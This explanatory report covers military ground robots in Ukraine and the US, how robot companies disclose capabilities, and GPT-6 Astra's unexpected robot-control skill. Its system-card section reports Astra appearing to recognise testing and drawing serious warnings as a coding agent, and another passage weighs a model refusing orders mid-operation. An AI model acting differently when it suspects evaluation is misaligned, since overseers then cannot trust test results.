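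Ukraine had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by August, nearly twice the number for all of 2025. Washington Monthly (2026) puts the annual goal at 50,000. More than 200 manufacturers supply the robots, and the number of military units using them rose from 117 in January to 230 in May. One manufacturer's chief executive said in late 2025 that a single brigade was losing two to five robots a day. If 50,000 robots a year were divided among 230 units, each would get about 0.6 a day, so either that brigade used unusually many robots or most units will run short.

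Very little of the fleet is autonomous in any strong sense. Bidochko reports that most systems described as autonomous follow a preset path or avoid simple obstacles, while an operator makes the important decisions. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. The estimate is one executive's impression rather than a count, but it is consistent with Bidochko's report.

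Armed robots get far more attention than their share of missions would suggest. A Droid TW 12.7, which carries a heavy machine gun, helped defend a road junction against repeated attacks in 2025. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a ground robot to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot fired on targets. Its machine gun had AI-assisted targeting. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from highlighting shapes on an operator's screen to choosing among them, so the term doesn't establish the robot's level in the table.

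Ukrainian forces have also attacked positions without sending in infantry. CEPA, a Washington think tank, dates one of the first such assaults to December 2024 and describes a later one near Kupiansk, in which ground robots and drones cleared a Russian strongpoint. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, warns against expecting real-life Terminators. People still controlled the operation from a distance, but fewer of them had to be within range of enemy fire.

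It is uncertain how many lives ground robots save or how many soldiers they can replace. A Ukrainian General Staff model from 2024 estimated that systematic use of ground robots could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has suggested that robots could cut the need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent in a year. Both figures are projections rather than measured results.

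Analysts have documented at least 32 Russian ground robot models and confirmed that at least 20 have been used in combat, but Bidochko judges that Russia runs far fewer missions with them than Ukraine does. Ukrainian estimates of Russian losses conflict. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's own tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at 3,213 on 23 November. Some robots may have survived a hit or been hit several times, which would explain part of the gap. Even the lower figure would mean Russia has used thousands of ground robots.

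### Costly American vehicles and expendable Ukrainian ones

The Pentagon committed more than $115 million to ground robots in fiscal 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*, which relays a report from the trade publication Defense One. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Experience Prompts Pentagon to Expand UGV Use* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps allocated about $92 million of this to ROGUE Fires, an uncrewed truck that carries two anti-ship missiles with a range of roughly 200 km. The Corps is buying the launchers and has formed its first battalion around them. Forterra and Kodiak AI are supplying technology to let the trucks drive themselves.

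The contract with Overland AI, announced on 29 June 2026, is also a purchase. Defense News (2026) calls it the first of its kind for fully autonomous ground vehicles. The Marine Corps will use them to resupply the crewed trucks that shoot down drones and low-flying aircraft. A Marine will set a destination, and the vehicle will choose its own route. GeekWire reports that the contract is worth $19.7 million and covers more than a dozen vehicles, with the first deliveries due in early 2027.

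If the Corps receives 13 vehicles, each will cost about $1.5 million, including software, spare parts and services. At that price, the 22,000 robots Ukraine ordered would have cost $33 billion. The Marine Corps is paying more than Ukraine because its vehicle can keep going when the radio link fails and because the production run is small. Load capacity does not explain the difference. Overland released pictures of its ULTRA vehicle with the announcement, although Boots would not confirm that this was the model on order. An ULTRA carries about 450 kg, only 50% more than a TERMIT.

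Samuel Bendett, an analyst who studies military drones, told Defense One that Ukraine needs robots that are simple, cheap and easy to replace, with many commercial parts. According to the headline summary of *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots* (Croxton, 2026), many American vehicles are more complicated than the ones Ukraine buys.

One argument for the American choice, made by Boots, is that soldiers train to complete a mission when cut off from communications, and autonomous systems should meet the same standard. Another is that an army fighting far from home has to bring its spare robots and repair teams with it, so it can't replace losses as easily as a country fighting on its own territory near its own factories. But ordering a small number of expensive vehicles is also risky. Bidochko points out that two earlier US Army programmes for ground robots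 stalled over cost or survivability, and that a purchasing system designed to buy 40 machines over ten years can't buy 4,000 that will soon be obsolete. Autonomy is more valuable when communications are jammed, but heavy losses are a reason to buy cheaper vehicles. The dispute will matter less if self-driving equipment becomes cheap enough to put on an expendable vehicle.

*U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) describes the plan for GroundBreaker 1, a trial in which companies would bring complete vehicles to Camp Grafton, North Dakota, in mid-October. Each vehicle had to perform at least one job from a list that included carrying supplies, reconnaissance, clearing routes and evacuating casualties. Soldiers would operate the vehicles in realistic field conditions and comment on them. A company that did well might be asked to propose a prototype, but it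 would still be at least two steps from a production order. The Pentagon also wanted to add a ground robot section to its online drone marketplace and was still developing it in August.

The US Army is particularly interested in using robots for *breaching*, which means opening a path through mines and other obstacles. It is among the most dangerous jobs in land warfare. In June, *Preparing for the future fight* (Welch, 2026) reported that a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had carried out a robotic breach in a training exercise. A month later, *U.S. Army selects four contractors for Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability* (John, 2026) announced that the Army had chosen four companies to automate the work. Overland AI received two breaching contracts worth more than $34 million in August and September. The exercise was a trial, and the contracts pay for development.

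### Vehicles that search for targets

In a trial in mid-October 2026, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent four uncrewed vehicles across hilly ground at Fort Knox, Kentucky, to look for simulated enemy forces. The vehicles worked as a team to detect, track and engage these targets. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* quotes the rule that a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

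The need for approval is a policy, separate from what the vehicles can do. A machine that finds a target, follows it and waits for permission already has most of what it would need to fire without permission. Removing the wait might take only a small software change, but making the result safe enough for commanders to trust would take far more work. Video of such a vehicle would look the same whether or not a person had approved the shot, so outsiders depend on the army's account.

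The British Army has tested robots as scouts. *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026) reports that, in an exercise in Kenya, two tracked Gereon vehicles from ARX Robotics fed information directly into the Army's digital targeting network for the first time. The tenfold figure measures speed and doesn't show how often the network identified the wrong target, which matters more when a person has less time to check.

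Automatic fire is likely to spread first in defence against drones, because the targets arrive quickly and have nobody aboard. Roaten reports in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon* a contract of undisclosed value for Bullfrog, a gun turret that uses AI, for the Marine Corps' light air-defence vehicles. The US Army has also assessed the turret. The Marine Corps contract takes Bullfrog beyond a trial, but the label "autonomous weapon" does not show whether a person will approve each shot.

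### Uncrewed aircraft and swarms

Aerial drones are far more numerous than ground robots. Washington Monthly reports that Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than 7 million in 2026, which is about 140 times its annual goal for ground robots. Drones can fly over the mud and craters that stop ground vehicles, and the heaviest models now carry almost all the food, water and ammunition that reaches some forward positions.

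In a *swarm*, drones exchange information and divide the work among themselves, so one person can direct the group. Most drones in Ukraine still need one operator each. If 50 pilots launch 50 drones at once, the attack may look like a swarm from the ground, but it isn't one, because the pilots do all the coordinating.

Western armies are testing closer coordination between drones and ground forces. *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) describes a live-fire demonstration in November 2026 that combined coordinated drone strikes, armed ground vehicles and existing missile systems. The demonstration was a trial to evaluate options for future formations and did not commit the Army to buy anything. The British exercise in Kenya connected ground scouts with HX-2 drones, which are *loitering munitions*, flying weapons that can wait in the air before they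 strike. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Russian work on a swarm model called Roy and on ground robots that launch small attack drones, but these are projects and concepts, and there is much less evidence of use.

### Humanoids and robot dogs

Humanoids are at an earlier stage. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, reports that the US Army announced five winners of its xTechHumanoid competition on 29 September 2026, including Alex, a humanoid from IHMC Robotics. The Army wanted to assess how commercial humanoids could contribute to future operations, so winning is not evidence that a robot can do a soldier's job. The article describes mass-produced Terminators as still a long way off.

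The US Air Force is testing Digit, the humanoid that moves storage boxes for GXO, for aircraft inspection. Inspection suits the technology better than most military work. A hangar has a level floor and people nearby, and a robot that only looks at an aircraft avoids gripping and inserting objects, which many robots fail at. A wheeled robot with a camera on a mast could do part of the job, so Digit's legs and arms would have to be useful enough to justify the extra complexity.

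Chinese robot dogs have mainly appeared in shows and exercises. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and China displayed larger "robot wolves" at its military parade in Beijing in September 2025. A parade shows that the machines exist and that the government wants people to see them, but not how far they can walk on one battery, who controls the gun or how many the army owns.

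The robots that armies now buy in large numbers have neither legs nor hands. Tracks and wheels carry more weight than legs with less energy, and they don't fall over when the controller is slow. Legs are useful on stairs, in rubble and inside ships or buildings designed for people, and hands are useful where the equipment has handles and switches.

### Why battlefield autonomy differs from household skill

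Success at household work is weak evidence that a robot could carry military supplies, and vice versa, because the two jobs need almost opposite strengths. A robot that loads a dishwasher has to handle fragile objects of every shape, but it can usually pause to plan its next move. A robot that carries ammunition may never have to grasp anything, since soldiers load and unload it, but it has to keep moving through mud and over other bad ground while an enemy tries to destroy it and cut its radio link.

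The radio link is the most immediate problem. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, while supply routes now extend 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. At 15 km/h, the typical top speed, a 20 km route takes at least 80 minutes each way, and losing the video at any point can leave the vehicle stuck in a crater. Units switch among radio, Starlink satellite terminals, fibre-optic cable and aerial relays. Since mid-2026, Russia has used new equipment to jam the frequencies Starlink uses. Even without jamming, Starlink often has too little capacity for continuous video from an armed robot.

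Jamming also rules out running the model in a distant data centre, the arrangement that made general-purpose models useful in laboratories. Delay would be a problem even with a perfect connection. At 15 km/h, a vehicle would travel 77 metres during one of GPT-6 Astra's 18.6-second decisions. A self-navigating vehicle needs a smaller, faster network on its own computer, where weight, heat and power are limited. Boots says that with Overland's software, the vehicle perceives its surroundings, builds a representation of them, plans a route and controls its own wheels.

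Off-road terrain is also less predictable than a street or a warehouse aisle. Tall grass may be harmless or may hide a ditch, and a puddle may be one centimetre deep or a metre. DARPA's RACER programme tested self-driving vehicles at Fort Irwin in California. DARPA says the programme developed software that predicts what probably lies ahead from incomplete information and adapts quickly to unfamiliar ground. Ukrainian robots that do well on a test range often meet their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, and units modify them locally. People can also change the terrain to suit the robot, much as Amazon laid out warehouses around its carrying robots. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to become wider and smoother for ground vehicles to move through them safely.

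Tolerance for loss is the largest difference. Suppose a robot carries 300 kg per trip and has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round trip. On average, it will complete nine trips and deliver 2.7 tonnes before it is destroyed. An army may consider that a good return on a cheap machine that spared soldiers nine dangerous journeys. A household robot with a 10 percent chance of being destroyed on each errand would be impossible to sell. A vehicle that costs 100 times as much must survive about 100 times as many trips to match the cheap one's cost per delivery, which explains why Ukraine has accepted light protection and high losses.

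Autonomy would save operators the most time. If each of five self-driving vehicles needs help 10 percent of the time, at random, one operator will face two or more calls at once about 8 percent of the time. With ten vehicles, the figure is 26 percent. One person can therefore supervise several vehicles only if the vehicles seldom need help or can wait safely for it, and waiting is dangerous under drone surveillance. Bidochko lists correspondingly modest priorities for Ukraine, none of which involves choosing a target: navigating without GPS, switching automatically between communication channels, recognising hazards, and continuing or returning after the link fails.

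### General-purpose models and the dispute over autonomous weapons

General-purpose models are more likely to affect military robots by helping prepare and support missions than by steering the vehicle. They can write and debug control software, build simulated terrain and label video, as they already do for civil robots. The task in *Project Pilot*, finding and following a particular person with a drone, is also a surveillance task. A model at a headquarters could help plan routes for a mixed fleet or sort the images the fleet sends back. A delay of several seconds is acceptable for these jobs, and many can be done where communications are secure.

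This wider use led to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic sought assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

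The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

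The security argument has some force, but it is a better reason to control updates and test each version than to exclude one company. An army that depends on a model has reason to worry that the supplier could change the model's behavior, or that the model could refuse an instruction during an operation. The same concern applies to any supplier that updates its software, including the supplier of a military vehicle's driving software.

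Anthropic and the government also disagree about who should set the limits. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, but a restriction in a contract would remain until both parties agreed to change it. Anthropic wants a contractual assurance for that reason. The government objects that this would give a private company a say that voters never gave it in how the armed forces may fight.

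A contract banning autonomous weapons would also need a workable definition of human approval. A model that takes several seconds per decision is too slow to aim a gun from a moving vehicle, but it could search thousands of drone images and propose a list of targets. If an officer had five seconds to accept or reject each target, the system would meet a rule that a person must approve every strike, even though the model would have made most of the decision.

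## How companies show what their robots can do

Armies can classify their robots' results, but companies need customers, investors and engineers, so they have good reason to publicise theirs. Most of this publicity is voluntary, unlike a securities filing, and the company decides what to measure and what to release. The usual channels differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Channel | What an outsider can check | What the company still controls |
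|---|---|---|
| Promotional video | That the robot made the movement at least once, if the footage is genuine | Hidden operators, playback speed, the scene, the number of takes |
| Live demonstration | That it did so at normal speed in front of witnesses | Hidden operators, the scene, the choice of task |
| Technical report | Methods, trial counts and stated failures | Which tasks and trials to include |
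| Third-party benchmark | A score under somebody else's rules | Whether to take part, and how to prepare |
| Released weights or open access | Any task the outsider can set up | Training data and, for an online model, later changes |

The order is only a guide. A report that lists every failed trial can be more informative than a benchmark score from a simulator.

### What a video can conceal

In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of Optimus, the company's humanoid, folding a shirt. A person's gloved hand was visible at the edge of the picture, moving in time with the robot's. In a follow-up post, Musk said that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, but promised that it would eventually fold shirts anywhere, without needing a fixed table and a box holding a single shirt. The clip therefore relied on a human operator and on a scene that suited the robot,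 and a casual viewer could have missed both.

Editing can also hide slowness. At eight times normal speed, a five-minute chore takes 38 seconds on screen, and viewers may not notice unless a person, a clock or running water is in view. Cutting pauses has the same effect. In September 2026 someone used GPT-6 Astra to make a simulated four-legged robot walk by setting its joint targets 50 times per simulated second. 虎嗅's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that 250 calls to the model produced about five seconds of walking, and that the simulation stopped during every call. If each call took the 18.6 seconds that NVIDIA measured on other tasks, those five seconds took about 77 minutes to produce.

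Discarded takes are the hardest to detect because they leave no trace in the footage. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a robot succeeds 22 percent of the time, close to Astra's average on RoboDojo, and a film crew records ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.78¹⁰, or about 8 percent, so the crew has about a 92 percent chance of recording at least one success.

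| True success rate | At least one clean take in 10 | At least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 22% | 92% | almost certain |
| 90% | almost certain | almost certain |

The finished clip would look much the same whether the robot succeeds 22 or 90 percent of the time, so a buyer can't use it to judge how reliable the robot is. An uncut recording of several attempts in a row is much better evidence. A robot with a 90 percent success rate would complete five in a row 59 percent of the time, while one with a 22 percent rate would do so in about one of every 1,900 sets of five attempts.

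OpenAI's earlier robotics work shows that a video can give a different impression from a success rate. In 2019 the company released footage of a robot hand solving a Rubik's Cube. 宋 recalls that the hand kept working while wearing a glove, with some of its fingers tied together, and while researchers prodded it with a toy giraffe. OpenAI's accompanying paper reported that the hand succeeded 60 percent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, and 20 percent with the hardest scrambles. It also explained that an ordinary algorithm worked out the solution and the neural network only moved the fingers. Although OpenAI disclosed these details, far more people watch a video than read the paper behind it.

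Companies could solve much of the problem by putting the success rate next to the video. In 2019, Boston Dynamics posted a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing gymnastics and wrote under it that the routine succeeded about 80 percent of the time.

### Remote operators at Tesla and 1X

A live audience sees a robot move at normal speed and make mistakes, but may not know who is controlling it. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Musk's presentation did not mention remote operators. Bloomberg reported a few days later that people had remotely controlled some of the robots' abilities. During the event, one robot had told a guest, who filmed the conversation, that a human was assisting it. Robert Scoble, a technology commentator who attended, wrote that a Tesla engineer had said AI controlled the walking.

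If the engineer's account is right, the event showed real progress in balance and movement through a crowd, but it was poor evidence of autonomous conversation or bartending, the abilities guests were most likely to remember. A sign on the bar saying "walking: autonomous; hands and voice: remote operator" would have corrected the impression at almost no expense.

The robotics company 1X was more open about using human operators. In October 2025 it began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid priced at $20,000, or $499 a month. Joanna Stern, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, tested the robot before the launch and reported that a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

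1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that the company needed data from customers' homes to improve the robot. Owners would be able to book a session with a remote operator for chores that NEO could not do alone. 1X said that operators could take over only with the owner's approval, that its software could blur people in the video, and that owners could bar the robot from parts of the home.

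A customer who accepts those terms has not been misled about the operator, but still needs to know how often the robot relies on one, because that affects privacy and whether the business can last. At a hypothetical wage of $17 an hour, one hour of remote work a day would cost 1X about $510 a month, slightly more than the subscription brings in. So a fall in operator hours per home would be better evidence of progress than a video of a new chore.

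### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure and BMW described the same deployment differently. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had described a fleet of its humanoid robots doing complete jobs at BMW's factory in South Carolina. *Fortune* reported in April 2025 that, according to a BMW spokesperson, a single robot was operating at a time and had been practising with parts outside production hours. Adcock said the article contained falsehoods and that Figure had hired lawyers to pursue claims including defamation. BMW later confirmed that a robot was working during live production.

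In November 2025 Figure published totals for the whole project. Over 11 months, its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. These totals are for real factory work, but 1,250 hours is only 125 ten-hour shifts, which one robot working five days a week could complete in 25 weeks. The totals don't establish how many robots were working at any moment, but a very small deployment could have contributed to 30,000 cars because each car needed only a few parts from the robots.

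Figure also disclosed that the forearm failed more often than any other part, which is useful for planning maintenance. Its targets were more than 99 percent correct placements and no human interventions per shift. The actual number of interventions would be more useful to a factory manager than the target.

The dispute became public because BMW answered a reporter's questions. A customer knows how many robots are on site and what they do, and it has less reason than the manufacturer to exaggerate. But a customer may have signed a confidentiality agreement or want to look innovative itself, so its silence doesn't confirm the manufacturer's claims.

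### Trial counts in technical reports

A technical report improves on a video when it says how many attempts the robot made. Even then, a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. RoboCurve, which tests AI models on real robot arms, had Astra put a red block in a bowl 20 times, and it succeeded 19 times, or 95 percent. A standard way to find the true rates compatible with that result is to keep every value of *p* that satisfies

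|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of trials. The formula gives the Wilson 95 percent confidence interval, which for 19 successes in 20 trials runs from about 76 to 99 percent. A robot in that range could drop or misplace anywhere from about one block in four to one in a hundred. With 190 successes in 200 trials, the observed rate would still be 95 percent, but the interval would narrow to 91 to 97 percent.

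| RoboCurve result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, block in bowl | 19 of 20 | 76–99% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, block in bowl | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Astra, round puzzle piece in its slot | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

Twenty trials are thus enough to show that Astra did better than Fable 5.1 with the block, and much worse with the puzzle piece than with the block, but far too few to show that it is ready for a factory. RoboCurve's choice to report both tasks also matters, because the block results alone would have suggested a nearly reliable robot. With the puzzle piece, 虎嗅 reports, Astra often grasped the knob and carried the piece close to the slot, then failed at the final insertion.

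A company may also publish unfavorable results about its own product. In July 2026 Berman and colleagues at Anthropic tested language models on tasks ranging from simple simulated control problems to operating a real four-legged robot, with commands that ranged from individual motor movements to more general instructions. They reported the failures, including the success rates of 5.5 percent or less on kitchen tasks. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish poor results for its own models, which makes those results easier to believe. The report also gave outsiders a baseline for judging how unusual Astra was when it appeared two months later.

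### Outside benchmarks and open models

A company can choose the tasks for its own report, but not those in a third-party benchmark. Zhang and colleagues followed the official procedure of one such benchmark, RoboDojo, when they tested Astra. Some of them also work on RoboDojo, so they had an interest in attracting attention to it, but no obvious interest in making Astra win. They also published individual episodes with a warning, rare in promotional videos, that these examples show that a behaviour can occur, not how often it does.

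Benchmarks have weaknesses of their own. Developers can train on scenes that closely resemble the test, which raises the score without making the robot more adaptable. Many benchmarks run entirely in simulation, and O'Shei warns that simulated scores often don't match performance in real deployments. Companies can usually choose whether to submit their models, so the weakest products may never appear on the leaderboard.

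Outsiders can test a robot model most freely when they can run it themselves. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, released MolmoBot, a set of models for handling objects, along with the simulated environments and tools used to develop them. It trained the models entirely on synthetic data and reports that they can pick up objects and open drawers and cabinets on two kinds of robot. Other laboratories can download the models and test them on objects and drawers of their own choice.

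Physical Intelligence has released the weights of π0.5, which allowed RoboDojo to list an average success rate of 6.91 percent for the model. This gives buyers a result that the company didn't select, though it doesn't disprove the company's own demonstrations, because they involved different tasks and real robots.

OpenAI keeps Astra's weights private but sells online access to it, at a launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anyone with an account and a robot arm can therefore test it without OpenAI's help. But a company can change or withdraw an online model, and researchers could then be unable to repeat an experiment.

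### How Astra's robot skill became known

Open access was decisive for Astra because OpenAI's launch material gave no sign that the model could control a robot. The launch page of 3 September 2026 had 13 demonstration clips, on subjects including a tax form, a circuit board, a car transmission and a search for a flat. Neither the clips nor the tables of test scores involved a robot. OpenAI noted that some clips were "edited excerpts" and gave the full running times separately, a practice that robot companies could copy.

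Astra's scores did contain hints that it might be good at robotics. On BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, it scored 95.9 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate items on a computer screen, the score rose from 76.9 to 92.7 percent. Williams reports that the jump in spatial reasoning made people wonder about Astra's robotics ability.

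The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, posted a video on X. Simonian had connected Astra to an SO-101, a robot arm that costs about $150, given it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Astra planned where to start and used a camera to check the painting as it went. The post showed five attempts, and the last was very good. By including the earlier ones, Simonian gave viewers more information than most promotional videos do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the post.

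People outside OpenAI soon connected Astra to their own robots. Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave it a recording of a person doing a new task, and it copied the task with a robot arm on the first try. Others had it slice cucumbers, solve a Rubik's Cube in simulation and drive a car around a car park. These were still selected demonstrations, but outsiders made them on different equipment, so a trick by OpenAI could not explain them all.

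虎嗅 reported RoboCurve's measured results on 20 September, 17 days after the launch, and Zhang and colleagues had published their RoboDojo results by 1 October. These tests and others that autumn established the limits of Astra's skill, which no number of successful clips could have shown. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra's abilities had "kind of shocked people" in robotics, but that the model was not yet very useful.

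It is unclear when OpenAI noticed the skill, though its internal test records would settle the question. OpenAI says it rolled Astra out internally weeks before the launch, and it had a robotics team at the time, so the people most likely to try the model on a robot had the opportunity. But OpenAI told Shao that its researchers had begun the year expecting progress from video models, and a company that knew its new model could outperform specialised robot policies would have had a strong commercial reason to advertise it. Most likely, OpenAI knew little or nothing about the skill at launch, or had only informal results.

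### Robots in system cards and model cards

AI companies usually publish a *system card* or *model card* with a new model, describing the model's tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and detailed, but its sections on content safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitoring contain no test of robot control. The card's image tests measure whether Astra responds safely to harmful requests that include pictures, not whether it can tell how far away an object is.

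OpenAI revised the card on September 9, 22 and 29. The painting video had gone viral before the last two revisions, but the change log lists only clarifications about alignment, corrected health scores and additions about other products. Outside testers provided the missing information about what Astra can do with robots, and XDOF and Artificial Analysis have since measured its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

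How OpenAI decides what to test helps explain the omission. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework tracked three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Robot control is not on that list, and a robot arm that pauses for seconds before each movement is not an obvious danger. But a list of known risks is a poor way to find unexpected skills, and a robot following a model's instructions can damage equipment or hurt someone well before it becomes a severe risk.

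The same card shows that OpenAI can disclose results thoroughly. To estimate how often Astra would misbehave as a coding agent, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and reported 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave examples of what had gone wrong and acknowledged that Astra sometimes seemed to realise it was being tested. It also published critical findings from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Apollo Research, a safety organisation. A robotics section of similar quality would answer most of the questions that outsiders had to investigate.

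Google DeepMind has disclosed more about robots, partly because it sells models designed for them. When it released Gemini Robotics 1.5 in September 2025, it published a model card and test results on three kinds of robot, including the humanoid Apollo. It also developed ASIMOV, a set of tests for physical safety. Some questions are based on records of real injuries and test whether a model can recognise what could hurt someone. Others test whether it stays within a limit, such as the heaviest load a robot may lift.

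These tests check judgement, which is necessary but not sufficient for safe behaviour. A model may correctly answer that a pan of boiling water should stay away from the edge of the stove, then knock the pan over because it has misjudged the handle's position. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in their real-robot trials, where Astra often understood the task but its movements still damaged equipment. A complete safety test would also count collisions, excessive forces and emergency stops on real robots.

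Google DeepMind's approach also depends on knowing in advance which models will control robots. That assumption failed in 2026, when general-purpose models from several companies turned out to be able to control them. A company that tests only its designated robot models will miss this ability in its other products. Adding a basic robot test to every major release would be inexpensive. Ten attempts at each of RoboDojo's 42 tasks would cost about $1,600 at the $3.76 per episode that Wang and colleagues paid to run one of their simpler harnesses.

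### What a sound disclosure would state

Suppose a company wants to announce that its humanoid can load a dishwasher. A useful announcement would include the following, with invented figures as an example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials | 200 attempts, all counted; the robot finished 164 without help |
| Interventions | A remote operator took over in another 11, for 40 seconds on average |
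| Speed | Median of six minutes per load, with no pauses removed |
| Setting | 20 homes the robot had never entered, with the owners' own dishes |
| Failures | 25 unfinished loads, three broken dishes and one emergency stop |

The headline success rate is 82 percent, because the robot finished only 164 of the 200 loads without help. Counting the 11 loads that the operator rescued would raise it to 87.5 percent, which is a reasonable measure of the service as a whole but not of the robot's autonomy. The Wilson formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 76 to 87 percent for the rate without help. The actual uncertainty is somewhat larger, since ten attempts in the same kitchen are less informative than ten in different kitchens.

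The company should also define success before the trials begin. Otherwise it could later count a plate left leaning against the rack as a success, or dismiss a morning of failures as practice. If engineers update the software partway through, they should report the attempts before and after the update separately. The company should describe the failures as well as count them, because a robot that drops knives is more dangerous than one that stops just as often to ask for help.

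Video could still be part of this kind of disclosure if someone outside the company chose the clips. The company could number all 200 recordings and let a journalist or customer pick ten at random to watch uncut. If the robot's real success rate were 22 percent, the chance of seeing seven or more successes among those ten would be about one in 600.

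## What the law makes civil developers reveal

Companies choose whether to publish their robots' trial counts, interventions and failures. US and European laws require disclosure of other things, such as financial accounts, crashes and injuries. Each requirement applies only to certain companies, and only after a particular event.

| Duty | Who reports | Trigger | What the public sees | What can stay private |
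|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Companies that offer shares to the public | A listing, then regular accounts | Sales, losses, large orders, main risks | Facts too minor to matter to investors, some contract terms |
| US crash reports | Companies named in a federal order | A crash of a stated severity | Date, place, vehicle, injuries | Software version and description of the crash |
| California vehicle rules | Companies running self-driving vehicles on public roads | A permit application, collisions, regular reports | Permit holders, collisions | Tests on private land |
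| EU machinery rules | Manufacturers selling in the EU | Sale of the machine | A safety mark and, for buyers, instructions | The technical file |
| US workplace rules | The injured person's employer | Death or severe injury | A short injury record | How well the robot works |
| Frontier AI laws | Developers of the largest general-purpose models | A release or a serious incident | Safety framework, summary of risk tests | Trade secrets, most incident reports |

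### Company accounts

A company that offers shares to the public has to publish a prospectus describing its finances, business and main risks. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, had been in business for about ten years when the Shanghai exchange accepted its listing application on 20 March 2026. This gave the public its first look at the company's finances, according to Caixin Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026).

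Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to the filings cited in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (China Daily, 2026) puts total humanoid sales from 2023 to 2025 at 5,632, so nearly all of them came in 2025. Revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.70 billion yuan.

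These figures show that Unitree can build robots in quantity, but other parts of the prospectus show more about the robots' skill. Businesses mainly used its humanoids to greet visitors and show them around, which brought in roughly 50 to 70 percent of the humanoids' industry-application revenue, according to The Standard's *Unitree seeks to raise 4.2 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO*. Unitree also warned investors that it had not yet put its own general-purpose robot model into its products at scale, although it had tested the model in places such as its factory. A company has little reason to mention this limitation in a promotional video, but investors can bring claims against it if it leaves a serious risk out of a prospectus.

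Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit, began trading on the Nasdaq on 5 November 2026 (Turoczy, 2026, *First humanoid robot on the street*). It went public by merging with a listed shell company, and the merger required a detailed filing. The filing lists $1.8 million of sales in 2025, an operating loss of $140 million, and more than 65,000 operating hours for Digit at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

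The accounts also let outsiders check how much paid work the robots do at those nine sites. Sankar (2026), a venture investor, notes in *Agility Robotics* that Agility plans to rent out its next Digit for $8,500 a month. The line in the accounts that includes rental income was $213,349 in 2025. Even if all of it had been rent at that price, it would have covered only about two robots for a year. Sankar also found that related parties, mainly one investor who had ordered five robots, accounted for $1.1 million of the year's sales. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

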